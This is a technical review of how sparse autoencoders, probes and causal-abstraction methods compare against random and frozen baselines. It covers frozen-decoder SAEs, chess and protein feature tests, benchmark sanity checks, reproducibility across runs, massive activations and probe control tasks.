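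At layer 19, every BatchTopK and JumpReLU variant scored between 0.49 and 0.51, including the fully trained ones. At layer 16 of Llama, the range was 0.48 to 0.53. When a trained SAE does hardly better than an edit with no effect, a random one can match it by also failing. The results from these layers are therefore very weak evidence that the baselines are competitive at editing, although Korznikov and colleagues present them as confirmation that the baselines are competitive across layers and models. The scores may be low for several reasons. For example, the network may have already passed the information about a city to other token positions by that depth. Only the layer 12 experiments can show whether learned directions help with this task.

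The same problem affects the significance counts. On Llama, the trained BatchTopK SAE scored 0.533, significantly better than a Frozen Decoder SAE's 0.486, but neither could edit attributes reliably.

### The lazy-training hypothesis

The Soft-Frozen Decoder came closest to the fully trained SAE overall. The researchers built it after noticing that an ordinary JumpReLU SAE reached an explained variance of 0.80 after 5% of its training steps, compared with 0.86 at the end. After 10% of the steps, explained variance was 0.82 and most decoder directions were still close to their starting points, with cosine similarities concentrated around 0.8.

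They concluded that SAEs may be in a "lazy" training regime. In neural network theory, this means that a network fits its data while its weights stay close to their initial values. A lazy SAE would keep roughly the directions it started with and learn to combine them efficiently, without discovering new ones. This would fit earlier findings that SAEs with different random starting points learn different dictionaries from the same data.

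A probability argument supports the hypothesis. A decoder direction that must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random start can reach only a small region of the sphere of possible directions, called a spherical cap. For the SAE to have a latent pointing exactly along some feature of the network, that feature has to lie in one of the caps. With $n$ dimensions, $m$ latents and a minimum cosine of $\tau$, the probability that it does is at most

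$$m\,e^{-n\tau^2/2} = 73{,}728 \times e^{-2304 \times 0.64/2} \approx 5 \times 10^{-316}$$

This is effectively zero. The researchers infer that the Soft-Frozen Decoder's good scores must come from efficient combinations of nearly fixed random directions, made possible by "vanishingly small adjustments".

The bound is correct, but it rules out only an exact match. (By the same reasoning, close matches at a cosine of 0.99 or so are out of reach too.) It leaves room for a great deal of learning, because a cosine of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by 37 degrees. Let $d_0$ be the random start and $f$ a feature direction at right angles to it, both with length 1. The SAE can move the latent's direction to

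$$d = 0.8\,d_0 + 0.6\,f$$

This direction has length 1, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, and its cosine with $d_0$ is 0.8, so the constraint allows it. Its cosine with the feature is 0.6, while a random direction's would be about 1/√2304, or 0.02. The permitted movement can therefore make a latent almost 30 times as similar to a chosen feature as it would be by chance.

Several latents together can do better. Suppose four latents with unrelated starting points all turn towards $f$ in this way, and all are active with strength 1. Their contributions along $f$ add up to 4 × 0.6 = 2.4. Their random parts point in different directions and partly cancel, leaving a length of about √4 × 0.8 = 1.6. The cosine between the total and $f$ is 2.4/√(2.4² + 1.6²), or 0.83. With 10 such latents it is 0.92. An SAE with 160 active latents could use some of them this way and represent the feature well even though none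 of its latents pointed along it. Nobody has shown that Soft-Frozen SAEs do this, but the bound allows it.

The scores also suggest that the permitted movement matters. The strict Frozen Decoder and the Soft-Frozen Decoder can be compared with the same uniform starting distribution, so that the freedom to move is the main difference between them:

| BatchTopK, layer 12 | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Causal editing |
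|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Decoder, uniform start | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |
| Soft-Frozen Decoder, uniform start | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Fully trained, uniform start | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |

Allowing the directions to turn by up to 37 degrees closed 84% of the gap in explained variance and all of the gap in causal editing. If random directions were good enough on their own, the strict version would have done nearly as well, so the learned part of the decoder accounts for most of the success on these two measures. The results for prediction loss were similar. The Soft-Frozen Decoder's reconstructions preserved the network's predictions about as well as a trained SAE's, while those of the strict baselines did somewhat worse.

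The experiment shows that an SAE can reach high scores without moving its decoder directions far. Whether this counts as lazy depends on whether one considers 37 degrees a small change in a space where almost all pairs of directions are about 90 degrees apart. The reported measurements of an unconstrained SAE also cover only the first tenth of training. Explained variance rose from 0.82 to 0.86 after that, and the directions may have kept turning. A histogram of the final cosines and a test of where the directions moved would better show whether they were approaching features of the network.

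### The revised conclusion

In the abstract of their first version, Korznikov and colleagues concluded that SAEs in their current state "do not reliably decompose models' internal mechanisms". In the ICML abstract, they conclude instead that current metrics are not enough to certify that an SAE has learned meaningful features. The earlier conclusion went beyond the evidence, since similar scores for two SAEs can't establish that both are bad. The later one holds for the scores where a baseline comes close to a fully trained SAE, particularly auto-interpretability with a frozen decoder. Heap and colleagues narrowed their claim about random transformers in a similar way.

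The researchers describe their work as a contribution to evaluation standards, "not a verdict on SAEs as a paradigm". They note that they did not test transcoders, SAE relatives that predict a layer's output from its input, or crosscoders, which cover several layers with one dictionary. These have different training objectives, and how to design random baselines for them is an open question. If a future SAE beat the baselines by a wide margin, the researchers would consider that stronger evidence that it had learned real features.

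The latest version turns the baselines into a checklist for anyone who uses standard scores to argue that a new SAE design learns meaningful features:

1. Train all three frozen baselines on the same data and with the same settings as the new SAE. Use the covariance-based start for the Frozen Decoder and the uniform start for the other two.
2. Evaluate the new SAE and the baselines on every score that the argument relies on.
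3. Repeat the training with several random seeds where possible, to see whether the gaps are stable.
4. Interpret the gap for each score separately, without combining them into one verdict of pass or fail.

The last step would have prevented most of the confusion about whether the baselines "match". The checklist requires three additional training runs per seed, which is feasible when each run takes 12 hours but not for the largest SAEs. It also doesn't specify how large a gap has to be, or what to do when even the trained SAE scores near the floor, as happened with editing in two of the three layers.

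In the fullest published commentary, a survey, Shi and colleagues accept the central point that an autoencoder can score highly with directions that have hardly moved from their random starting positions. They treat the baselines as negative controls for particular scores. They add that frozen random dictionaries approach trained ones on several of these scores, but do worse when a few latents have to control the network's behaviour on a specific task.

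## Which measurements do separate learned features from random ones?

Several measurements give clearly different results for a trained system and a random control. Most test for something that can't be read from the current token, such as the position of a chess piece or the function of part of a protein. Others compare a dictionary's directions with random directions. Each measurement distinguishes trained systems from only some kinds of control.

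### Board positions and proteins

Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, used two small transformers, one trained on records of chess games and the other on Othello. Heap and colleagues contrasted this chess study with their own results on language. The models are given only lists of moves, never the board, but the chess model predicts a legal move 99.8% of the time, and linear probes can read the positions of the pieces from its activations. The rules of a game also give researchers a list of properties to look for, which they lack for ordinary text. Chess has 768 properties like "there is a white knight on f3", one for each of 12 kinds of piece on each of 64 squares, and Othello has 128.

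The researchers treated each latent as a detector that is on when its value exceeds some fraction of its maximum. They scored detectors with F1, which combines precision (how often the property is present when the latent is on) and recall (how often the latent is on when the property is present). They used two measures:

- **Coverage** takes the best F1 that any latent achieves for each property and averages over the properties.
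- **Board reconstruction** uses only latents with a precision of at least 0.95 in 1,000 games. It predicts the pieces in another 1,000 games from whichever of these latents are on, then calculates the F1 of the predicted boards.

As a control, they trained SAEs on copies of the transformers with random weights. These are the best scores for each technique:

| Technique | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction |
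|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE, random transformer | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| SAE, trained transformer | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probe, trained transformer | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

These gaps are much larger than the gaps in auto-interpretability scores. A likely reason is that a latent that responds only to the current token can't track the whole board. The latest move shows where one piece now stands, but whether there is a bishop on c4 can depend on a move made 20 turns ago.

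Board reconstruction separates the two networks better than coverage does, probably because a latent can raise coverage without detecting any property. If a property is present in a share $p$ of positions, a latent that is always on has a precision of $p$ and a recall of 1, so its F1 is $2p/(1+p)$. That is 0.4 for a square that black holds a quarter of the time, but only 0.06 for a chess property that is present 3% of the time. This difference may also be why the random Othello model has higher coverage than the random chess model. An SAE need not contain a latent that is always on, but one that is on most of the time has a similar F1. The precision requirement in board reconstruction excludes both kinds of latent.

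The researchers chose the properties themselves, and the best possible coverage is unknown. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders with Board Game Models*, a post about the project, points out that an SAE might describe a model faithfully and still score well below 1. The researchers also found surprisingly good coverage using the Othello model's raw MLP activations, without an SAE. The random control therefore shows that the activations contain learned information about the board, but not that an SAE is needed to find it.

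Simon and Zou (2024), in *InterPLM*, ran a similar test on a small version of ESM-2, a protein language model whose tokens are amino acids. They trained SAEs with about 10,000 latents on each of its six layers and compared the latents with 433 annotations from Swiss-Prot, a protein database that records features such as binding sites and structural domains. They counted a latent as matching an annotation if its F1 was above 0.5 on two separate sets of proteins.

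They calculated precision per amino acid but recall per domain, because a latent can identify a long domain from a few key positions. One latent responds to two positions in a type of domain that is hundreds of amino acids long. Its recall is 0.011 per amino acid but 1.0 per domain, since it found every such domain in the test set.

In the trained model, up to 2,548 latents per layer matched a biological annotation, compared with at most 46 individual neurons. Together, the latents covered up to 143 annotations. When Simon and Zou shuffled the model's weights and trained new SAEs, no latents matched the annotations, but hundreds were strongly associated with a single type of amino acid. These are the protein equivalent of the single-word latents in random language models. They would probably get a good auto-interpretability score with a description such as "active on leucine", whereas whether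 an amino acid belongs to a binding site depends on the surrounding sequence.

This separation is clean, but it covers only the latents that match existing biological annotations in Swiss-Prot. Fewer than 20% of the trained model's latents do, and the control provides no direct evidence about the rest.

### Matching symbols across notations

*Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (Yang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) tested latents on the practical task of matching items in one system to their counterparts in another. Examples include matching a theorem written for the proof assistant Lean 4 to its Metamath version, or the class "trainstation" in one database to "RailwayStation" in another.

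The language model Gemma-2-9B reads each item in context, and an SAE with 131,072 latents encodes the activations. The researchers average each latent's values over the item's tokens, then multiply the average by a rarity weight:

$$\log\frac{N}{1 + n}$$

Here $N$ is the number of items in the collection and $n$ is the number that activate the latent. Negative weights are set to zero. In a collection of 1,000 items, a latent active on all of them gets a weight of 0, and one active on nine gets 4.6. The predicted match is the candidate whose weighted values have the highest cosine similarity with the original item's.

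Their control is a random dictionary with the same number of latents and about the same number active on average. Like the frozen baselines, it keeps the language model's trained weights, so it tests what the SAE learned. The score is the mean reciprocal rank, which is the average of 1 divided by the correct candidate's rank.

| Task | Learned, weighted | Random, weighted | Learned, unweighted | Random, unweighted |
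|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lean 4 to Metamath | 0.661 | 0.146 | 0.095 | 0.156 |
| Lean 4 to HOL Light | 0.898 | 0.349 | 0.493 | 0.484 |
| Lean 4 to Isabelle | 0.961 | 0.865 | 0.882 | 0.845 |
| Chinese to English terms | 0.754 | 0.533 | 0.404 | 0.482 |
| Russian to English terms | 0.765 | 0.542 | 0.252 | 0.448 |
| Mouse to human anatomy | 0.886 | 0.788 | 0.801 | 0.791 |

With rarity weighting, the learned dictionary outperforms the random one in all these comparisons. Without that weighting, it performs about as well as the random one on some tasks and clearly worse on others. The same SAE can therefore pass or fail a random control depending on how researchers use its latents.

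The unweighted scores are worse because latents that are active on almost every token dominate the comparison. One latent, described as "mathematical or programming notation", is active on 99% of the tokens in a large text collection. In a sample of correct matches, latents active on more than 1% of those tokens accounted for between 56% and 91% of the unweighted similarity, depending on the task. With weighting, they accounted for at most 6%.

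The learned dictionary's advantage is also small when the two notations look alike. Isabelle statements resemble Lean 4 statements, and the random dictionary does well there. Programs that solve the same problem in different languages often share variable names. In searches that started from C# programs, the learned and random dictionaries both scored 0.479.

The control is slightly weaker than it should be because the random dictionary used a single threshold for all its latents, while the SAE had learned one for each. The average number of active latents was close (122.6 for the random dictionary and 127.8 for the SAE), but with the single threshold, the random dictionary's median was only 50, and 11% of its latents were never active in the sample used to set the threshold. This could explain part of a gap of 0.1, but is unlikely to explain a gap of 0.5.

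Another concern is that the rarity weights came from the items being matched. Yang and colleagues decided in advance to count this as a limitation if a score dropped by more than 0.05 when the weights came from a separate library. The Metamath score fell by more than that, from 0.661 to 0.588, but stayed far above the 0.210 for the model's raw activations. The HOL Light score barely changed.

### The geometry of the dictionary

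*Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) compares dictionaries without using any text. A dictionary has more directions than dimensions, so some interference between them is unavoidable. With $m$ directions in $n$ dimensions, the average squared interference can't be lower than

$$W = \frac{m - n}{n(m - 1)}$$

SmolLM2-135M has 576 dimensions, and the SAEs in this study have 64 times as many latents, or 36,864. With these sizes, the floor is about 0.0017, equivalent to a typical overlap of 0.04.

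How close a dictionary can get to this floor depends on a quantity called leverage. If $D$ is the matrix whose columns are the directions $d_j$, each with length 1, the leverage of direction $j$ is

$$h_j = d_j^{\top}(DD^{\top})^{-1}d_j$$

Leverage is high for a direction that stands apart from the others and low for one in a crowded region. The leverages always add up to $n$. The lowest interference that a given dictionary allows, divided by the floor, is

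$$R = \frac{n}{m(m-n)}\Big(\sum_j \frac{1}{h_j} - m\Big)$$

This ratio, $R$, is 1 when every direction has the same leverage, and higher otherwise. The three directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8) have leverages of 0.82, 0.68 and 0.5. The third has the lowest leverage because it lies between the other two. The sum of $1/h_j$ is 4.69, so $R = \frac{2}{3}(4.69 - 3)$, or about 1.13. Three directions spaced 120 degrees apart would each have a leverage of 2/3, so $R$ would be 1.

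Random directions also have ratios close to 1, so such a ratio doesn't show that training found an efficient arrangement. Seven random dictionaries, matched in size to real ones, had ratios between 1.0000 and 1.0005. The study also measured 40 published matrices from trained models (24 SAE decoders and 16 MLP weight matrices). All were further from the floor than their random controls, with ratios from 1.0055 to 1.2018.

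SAE training might cause this unevenness regardless of what the network had learned. The SmolLM2 pair tests this because EleutherAI, a research group, used the same recipe and data to train SAEs on SmolLM2-135M and on a randomly initialized copy. At the ten layers tested, the random network's SAEs had ratios between 1.0038 and 1.0065, while the trained network's had ratios of at least 1.0105. In this pair, then, the extra unevenness comes from what the network learned.

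By this measure, the trained dictionaries are arranged less efficiently than random ones, so a higher ratio doesn't mean a better dictionary. A ratio of 1 doesn't mean that a dictionary is useful either, because several copies of the same set of perpendicular directions would score exactly 1, though nobody could tell which copy was active. No universal cut-off separates trained from random, since the lowest ratio among the 40 trained matrices falls within the random SmolLM2 range.

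The test also has not ruled out that the gap comes from the overall shape of the activations, without the SAE having found any individual features. A trained network's activations vary much more along some directions than others. Random directions drawn to follow that variation, as in one version of Korznikov and colleagues' frozen baselines, would also have uneven leverage. Latents that are never active also affect the ratio, and only one pair of models was available.

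### Benchmarks tested on broken autoencoders

A useful benchmark should at least give a low score to a deliberately broken SAE. Chanin made two degraded versions of a published SAE with about 16,000 latents for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The first has a shuffled decoder, so each latent activates on the right inputs but contributes another latent's direction. The second has random weights and a threshold chosen so that about as many latents are active as in the original.

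He scored all three on six SAEBench measures, including spurious correlation removal (SCR) and targeted probe perturbation (TPP). SCR starts with a classifier trained on examples in which two attributes, such as profession and gender, always occur together. It removes the latents most associated with the unwanted attribute and measures how much of the classifier's bias disappears. TPP removes the latents that matter most for recognizing one class and checks whether this harms recognition of that class more than of others.

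| Measure | Original | Shuffled decoder | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, original suite, five latents | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| Sparse probing, larger suite, five latents | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| Auto-interpretability | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| RAVEL | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |
| SCR, 10 latents removed | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| TPP, 10 latents removed | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

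The random SAE scores below the original on all six measures. But this control is easier to beat than the frozen baselines, because only a single threshold in it adapts to the network. Even so, it does well on sparse probing. It scores 0.744 on the original suite, where guessing gives 0.5, and so keeps 68% of the original SAE's advantage over guessing. A researcher who saw only that score might take it for a weak but meaningful SAE.

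Sparse probing and auto-interpretability don't use the decoder, so they can't detect the shuffling. RAVEL detects it easily. Its score is 0.29, well below the roughly 0.5 that an edit with no effect would get, presumably because the shuffled decoder damages the activation so badly that attributes meant to stay the same change too. Korznikov and colleagues' Soft-Frozen Decoder scores well on RAVEL because its encoder and decoder learned to work together, whereas the shuffled decoder no longer fits its encoder.

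The result for TPP is less convincing than Chanin suggests. He says the drop from 0.046 to 0.004 is well outside the noise, but the original's score had a standard deviation of 0.029 over three runs.

A measure should also score better SAEs higher. Chanin tested this on artificial data with 16,384 known features. He trained 35 SAEs with 4,096 latents each and built a perfect one by hand, using the exact directions and strengths of the first 4,096 features. SCR ranked the perfect SAE below 11 of the 35 trained ones, even at its usual setting of 10 removed latents.

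He then calculated the rank correlation between each measure's scores for the SAEs and how closely the SAEs' directions matched the true features. Sparse probing had a correlation of 0.70 with a single latent and a single target feature. TPP had −0.03 at its usual setting. SCR had 0.65 with 10 latents removed but −0.64 with 500 removed, so at that setting it tended to give worse SAEs higher scores.

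SCR and TPP also failed on SAEs for Gemma-2-2B. With 500 latents removed, both scores fell as the SAEs trained. Chanin recommends against using either.

Sparse probing performed best among the measures that could be checked against known features. But with 16 latents, nearly every trained SAE scored above 0.99 on single features, even though some matched the true directions much better than others. Sparse probing is therefore more useful for detecting poor SAEs than for ranking good ones. Auto-interpretability needs real text and RAVEL needs a real language model, so neither can be checked this way with artificial data.

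### Agreement between training runs

If a latent corresponds to a feature of the network, an SAE trained from a different random initialization should have a matching latent. Researchers usually test this by finding the decoder direction in the second SAE that is most similar to the latent's own. Even random dictionaries have some similarity by this measure, in an amount that depends on their size. An average similarity of 0.35 would be about what chance produces for SAEs on Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data, but far above chance for their much larger Gemma-2-2B SAEs.

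*Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders*, an ICML 2026 workshop paper, compares every agreement score with that of random dictionaries. When SAEs had limited training on a stored set of activations, their reconstruction error could appear to have settled while the similarity of their decoder directions between runs was still within 1.5% of the random value. If random dictionaries scored 0.200, for example, these SAEs would score at most 0.203. Longer training made the directions more similar, but agreement on when latents were active and what they did took longer to improve.

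The amount of data has a similar effect. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) trained SAEs on between 5 million and 50 million tokens and compared each with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. In one set of SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, reconstruction and sparse probing were already close to the reference at 5 million tokens, but only 2% of latents had a strict one-to-one match in the reference. That share rose to 29% at 50 million tokens. Auto-interpretability sometimes got worse with more data. Standard scores can therefore approach their final values long before the dictionary stabilizes.

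A settled dictionary need not be correct either. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (Plascencia, 2026) trained 200 SAEs on artificial data whose features tend to occur together. The SAEs reconstructed the data almost perfectly, but none recovered all the true features. The median similarity between a learned direction and its closest true feature was 0.5 to 0.7, far below the 0.95 required for recovery.

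Some studies count matches above a threshold instead of averaging similarity, which changes the baseline. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) counted two latents as matching if each was the other's closest counterpart and their cosine was at least 0.7. Only 1.1% to 3.9% of latents matched between SAEs trained from different starting points on the same network. The paper gives no figure for random dictionaries, but it would be practically zero, because for an SAE of that size on Gemma-2-2B, the chance that a random dictionary has any direction that close to a given latent is below $10^{-240}$. The few matches are therefore not coincidences.

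Borobia and colleagues also compared SAEs from a network before and after pruning, which sets some of its weights to zero. After light pruning, between 50% and 80% of latents matched. They attribute the difference from the earlier 1.1% to 3.9% to genuine preservation of features. But these comparisons appear to use the same random seed for both SAEs, and an SAE's directions can stay fairly close to where they started, so much of the agreement could come from the shared starting point. Comparing SAEs trained with different seeds on the two networks would show how much.

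### A few huge values can inflate explained variance

Massive activations also make explained variance a problematic measure in many trained language models. These are enormous values that some tokens produce in a few coordinates of the residual stream. Because variance depends on squared distances, they can make one direction account for nearly all of it. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that the first principal component, the direction of greatest variation, accounts for 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of ten models.

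An SAE can reconstruct this one direction very well and score highly even if it does badly on everything else. If the direction has a share $w$ of the variance and its reconstruction is nearly perfect, then

$$\text{unexplained share of the rest} \approx \frac{1 - \text{explained variance}}{1 - w}$$

When $w = 0.99$, an SAE with an explained variance of 0.995 leaves half of the other 1% of the variance unexplained. In Qwen-2.5-7B, Delisle and Tan's SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the fraction $w$ unexplained.

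The same direction also interferes with reproducibility. Delisle and Tan ranked GPT-2 latents by how much removing each one raised the prediction loss. On average, 47 of the top 50 had no match in another training run, compared with about 27 of 50 latents chosen at random, although one would expect the latents that matter most to predictions to recur most reliably.

A two-dimensional example shows why. Suppose the dominant direction is (1, 0) and the activation is (16, 0). An SAE can use one latent with direction (1, 0) and value 16, or two latents with directions (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6), each with value 10, because their second coordinates cancel. Both solutions reconstruct the activation exactly, as do infinitely many others, so different training runs end up with different ones. Removing the first latent of the pair leaves (8, −6), which introduces a large error in the second coordinate,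 which was 0. The latent then looks very important, even though its direction was arbitrary.

TopK does not favor either solution as long as both stay within its limit on active latents. An L1 penalty favors the first, because its total activity is 16 and the second's is 20. Adding a small L1 penalty to TopK on GPT-2 raised the share of top-50 latents that recur from 6% to 95%, with almost no change in reconstruction. Removing the dominant direction before training the SAE and adding it back afterwards raised the share to between 73% and 99.5% in the affected models, but only 44% to 68% of latents across the whole dictionary recurred. Gemma-2-2B, which several of the studies above used, is less affected, and 80% or more of its top-50 latents recurred without any correction.

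Massive activations could also distort comparisons between trained and random transformers. They develop during training, so a network with random weights probably lacks them. In three models from the Pythia family, which Heap and colleagues also used, the dominant direction accounts for 93% to 96% of the variance in the middle layer. An SAE for the trained network could therefore explain more variance than one for the random network just by reconstructing that direction. A fairer test would measure explained variance after removing the direction from both networks' activations.

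## Can probes and causal abstraction find an algorithm in an untrained network?

Yes, both can. A probe can read parts of speech from an untrained encoder almost as accurately as from a trained one. Language models with random weights have received perfect scores under causal abstraction, which tests a proposed algorithm by altering activations. Both methods train an extra component on top of the network, which can learn the task on its own. Limiting what this component can learn, or testing it on new words, restores much of the difference between trained and untrained networks.

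### Why probes work on random encoders

Each word stays recognizable in a random transformer's activations. This produces single-word latents, and probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a network's activations, can exploit it too. Most English words nearly always have the same part of speech, so a probe can memorize which tag goes with which word.

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained probes to choose among 45 part-of-speech tags using activations from the two main layers of ELMo, a 2018 language model. For comparison, they ran ELMo's word vectors through an untrained network of the same general type. A linear probe was 96.3% accurate on the untrained network and 96.6% accurate on ELMo's second layer. Judged by accuracy alone, the second layer appears to have learned almost nothing about parts of speech.

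To find out how much a probe can memorize, they invented control tasks. A control task gives each word in the vocabulary a random tag, which the word keeps wherever it appears. "Run" might always be a preposition and "dog" always an adverb. Because these tags have nothing to do with grammar, a probe can get them right only by recognizing the word and remembering its tag. The difference between the two accuracies is the probe's selectivity:

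$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

On ELMo's first layer, a linear probe tagged 97.2% of words correctly on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, so its selectivity, the difference between the two, was 26.0 points. An MLP probe with 1,000 hidden neurons tagged 97.3% correctly on the real task and 92.8% on the control task, for a selectivity of 4.5 points. The MLP's slightly higher accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo, because the same probe can learn almost any assignment of tags to words.

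| Activations | Linear: real task | Linear: control | Linear: selectivity | MLP: real task | MLP: control | MLP: selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 | 97.1 | 95.5 | 1.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 | 97.0 | 88.2 | 8.8 |

With the linear probe, ELMo's second layer leads the untrained network by 0.3 points in accuracy but by 10.8 points in selectivity. Memorizing words is harder from the second layer than from the untrained network, but the probe does about as well on the real task, so it must be using something other than word identity. Shrinking the MLP's hidden layer to 10 neurons raised its selectivity on the first layer to 16.6 and lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points. Dropout, then the most popular way to restrain a probe, did not reliably improve selectivity.

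Control tasks have their own problems. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that they remove ambiguity. In English, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but a control task gives it only one tag, so the ideal solution is pure memorization. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested the assumption that control accuracy depends only on the probe. Control accuracy dropped substantially with a random model, so it depends on the activations too. Hewitt and Liang's control accuracy also varied with the activations, but it was highest for the untrained network.

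The method from the ELMo experiments is still in use. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives each distinct word a random part-of-speech tag and calculates selectivity in the same way. A control task measures what the probe can memorize but not how much of the result requires training, so it complements a comparison with a randomized network.

### Sentiment in a random BERT

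*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* includes a small demonstration with BERT, another language model from 2018. The researchers gave BERT random weights, fed it 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews, and averaged its activations over each sentence. They looked for sentiment in two ways.

First, they correlated each principal component of the activations at each layer with whether the review was positive or negative. Some of the correlations were significant at the 5% level. Second, they trained a simple probe on each layer, and it predicted the sentiment of unseen sentences better than chance.

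The correlations are what one would expect from running many tests. If there were 600 combinations of layer and component, and none were related to sentiment, about 30 would still pass a 5% test. With 300 sentences, a correlation of about 0.11 is enough to pass. A Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests, would raise the requirement to more than 0.22. The researchers left out the correction to imitate the original salmon study, and they don't expect these weak correlations to remain significant with it.

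The paper calls the whole demonstration an easy case and says such a correction removes it, but this is convincing only for the correlations. The probe involves one test per layer, and its signal is probably real. Reviews contain words like "wonderful" and "awful", and a random network preserves enough information about them for a probe to predict sentiment. The mistake would be to credit BERT with finding the sentiment.

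A larger experiment compared the trained BERT with 100 random versions on 1,000 sentences. Probes on every trained layer did much better than guessing. Later layers showed an upward trend, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random networks. BERT may still have learned something about sentiment, because the probes used averaged activations and little data, which could have hidden a real difference.

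The same comparison did show learned structure on two other tasks. For parts of speech, probes did better on BERT's middle layers than on the random networks. For the latitude and longitude of named places, the comparison used Pythia-160M and randomized everything except the token embeddings. A linear probe on the embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in location. Random layers reduced this to about 38% by the end of the network, while trained layers slightly improved it. The final trained layers clearly beat the random ones, but much of the location information was already in the embeddings.

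### Causal abstraction, step by step

Even a well-controlled probe can't show that the network uses the information the probe finds. Causal abstraction tests this by changing activations and checking whether the output changes as a proposed algorithm predicts. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) examines how far this evidence can be trusted. One of the paper's tasks, simplified here to use letters, shows how causal abstraction works.

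The network takes four letters as input. It should output "true" if the letters match in both the first pair and the second pair, or in neither. The proposed algorithm computes two intermediate variables. $L$ is 1 if the first pair matches and −1 if it doesn't, and $R$ is defined the same way for the second pair. The algorithm outputs "true" when $L = R$.

Now imagine a network with two neurons whose activation is $h = (L + R,\; L - R)$, and which answers "true" when the first number is larger than the second, ignoring signs. Neither neuron holds $L$ or $R$ by itself. **An alignment map** is an invertible function that rewrites the activation in new coordinates, each assigned to a variable of the algorithm or left unused. Here a suitable map is

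$$\phi(h) = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\,(h_1 + h_2,\; h_1 - h_2)$$

which gives about $(1.41L,\; 1.41R)$, so the first coordinate holds $L$ and the second holds $R$.

**An interchange intervention** takes two inputs, a base and a source, and copies one variable's value from the source to the base:

| | Letters | $L$ | $R$ | Activation | After the map | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | A A B C | 1 | −1 | (0, 2) | (1.41, −1.41) | False |
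| Source | D E F F | −1 | 1 | (0, −2) | (−1.41, 1.41) | False |
| Base with the source's $L$ | | −1 | −1 | (−2, 0) | (−1.41, −1.41) | True |

To make the last row, the researcher copies the first mapped coordinate from the source, applies the inverse map to get the activation (−2, 0), and runs the rest of the network, which outputs "true". The algorithm gives the same answer, because changing $L$ to −1 makes $L$ equal to $R$. Copying a raw neuron instead would have failed. The first neuron is 0 for both inputs, so copying it changes nothing, and copying the second gives (0, −2), for which the network still outputs "false".

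**Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA)** is the share of interchange interventions for which the network's answer matches the algorithm's. If 930 of 1,000 match, the IIA is 0.93. In a task with two equally likely answers, random guessing gives an IIA of about 0.5.

Researchers rarely know the right map in advance, so they train one. The usual method is distributed alignment search (DAS), which keeps the network and the algorithm fixed and adjusts the map until the network's answers after an intervention match the algorithm's. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) describes DAS as a gradient-based search over linear subspaces. Because DAS trains the map on the algorithm's answers, a powerful enough map can learn the algorithm from them.

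### A map from any network to any algorithm

Sutter and colleagues prove that if the alignment map can be arbitrarily complicated, one exists for any algorithm and any network that meet five conditions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as sentences are.
2. Different inputs always give different activations, at every layer.
3. At every layer, each possible answer has some activation that leads to it.
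4. The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

The theorem covers interventions whose values come from real inputs, which are the ones researchers use in practice. The proof works because no two inputs share an activation, so the map can in effect identify each input from its activation. The map stores the variable's value in one coordinate and the remaining information in the others. An intervention then creates combinations of coordinates that no input produces. The inverse map can be chosen to send each of these combinations to an unused activation that makes the network give the algorithm's answer.

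Sutter and colleagues also prove that transformers with random weights meet the second condition with probability 1, assuming infinitely precise numbers. However, these transformers fail the fifth condition, so the theorem doesn't cover them. The fifth condition is needed because a map can't improve the network's ordinary answers. If nothing is copied, the inverse map undoes the map, and a network that can't do the task still gets it wrong. But IIA is calculated on interventions, so it can be high even when ordinary accuracy is at chance.

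### Perfect scores for random language models

To see what happens in practice, the researchers compared three kinds of map:

- **Identity maps** leave the activation unchanged, so each variable has to sit in its own set of neurons. A greedy search chooses the neurons.
- **Orthogonal maps** rotate or reflect the space, as in the example above, so each variable can lie along any set of perpendicular directions. The original version of DAS uses these, and they are what Sutter and colleagues mean by linear maps.
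- **Reversible networks** are neural networks designed to have an exact inverse. They can bend the space, and become more flexible with more layers or neurons.

The first experiment used the matching task, with short vectors instead of letters and an MLP with three layers of 16 neurons. With orthogonal maps, IIA fell sharply in the third layer, which seemed to show where the network stopped representing the separate matches. With a reversible network as the map, IIA was almost perfect at every layer. On an MLP with random weights, the most flexible map reached an IIA of over 80%.

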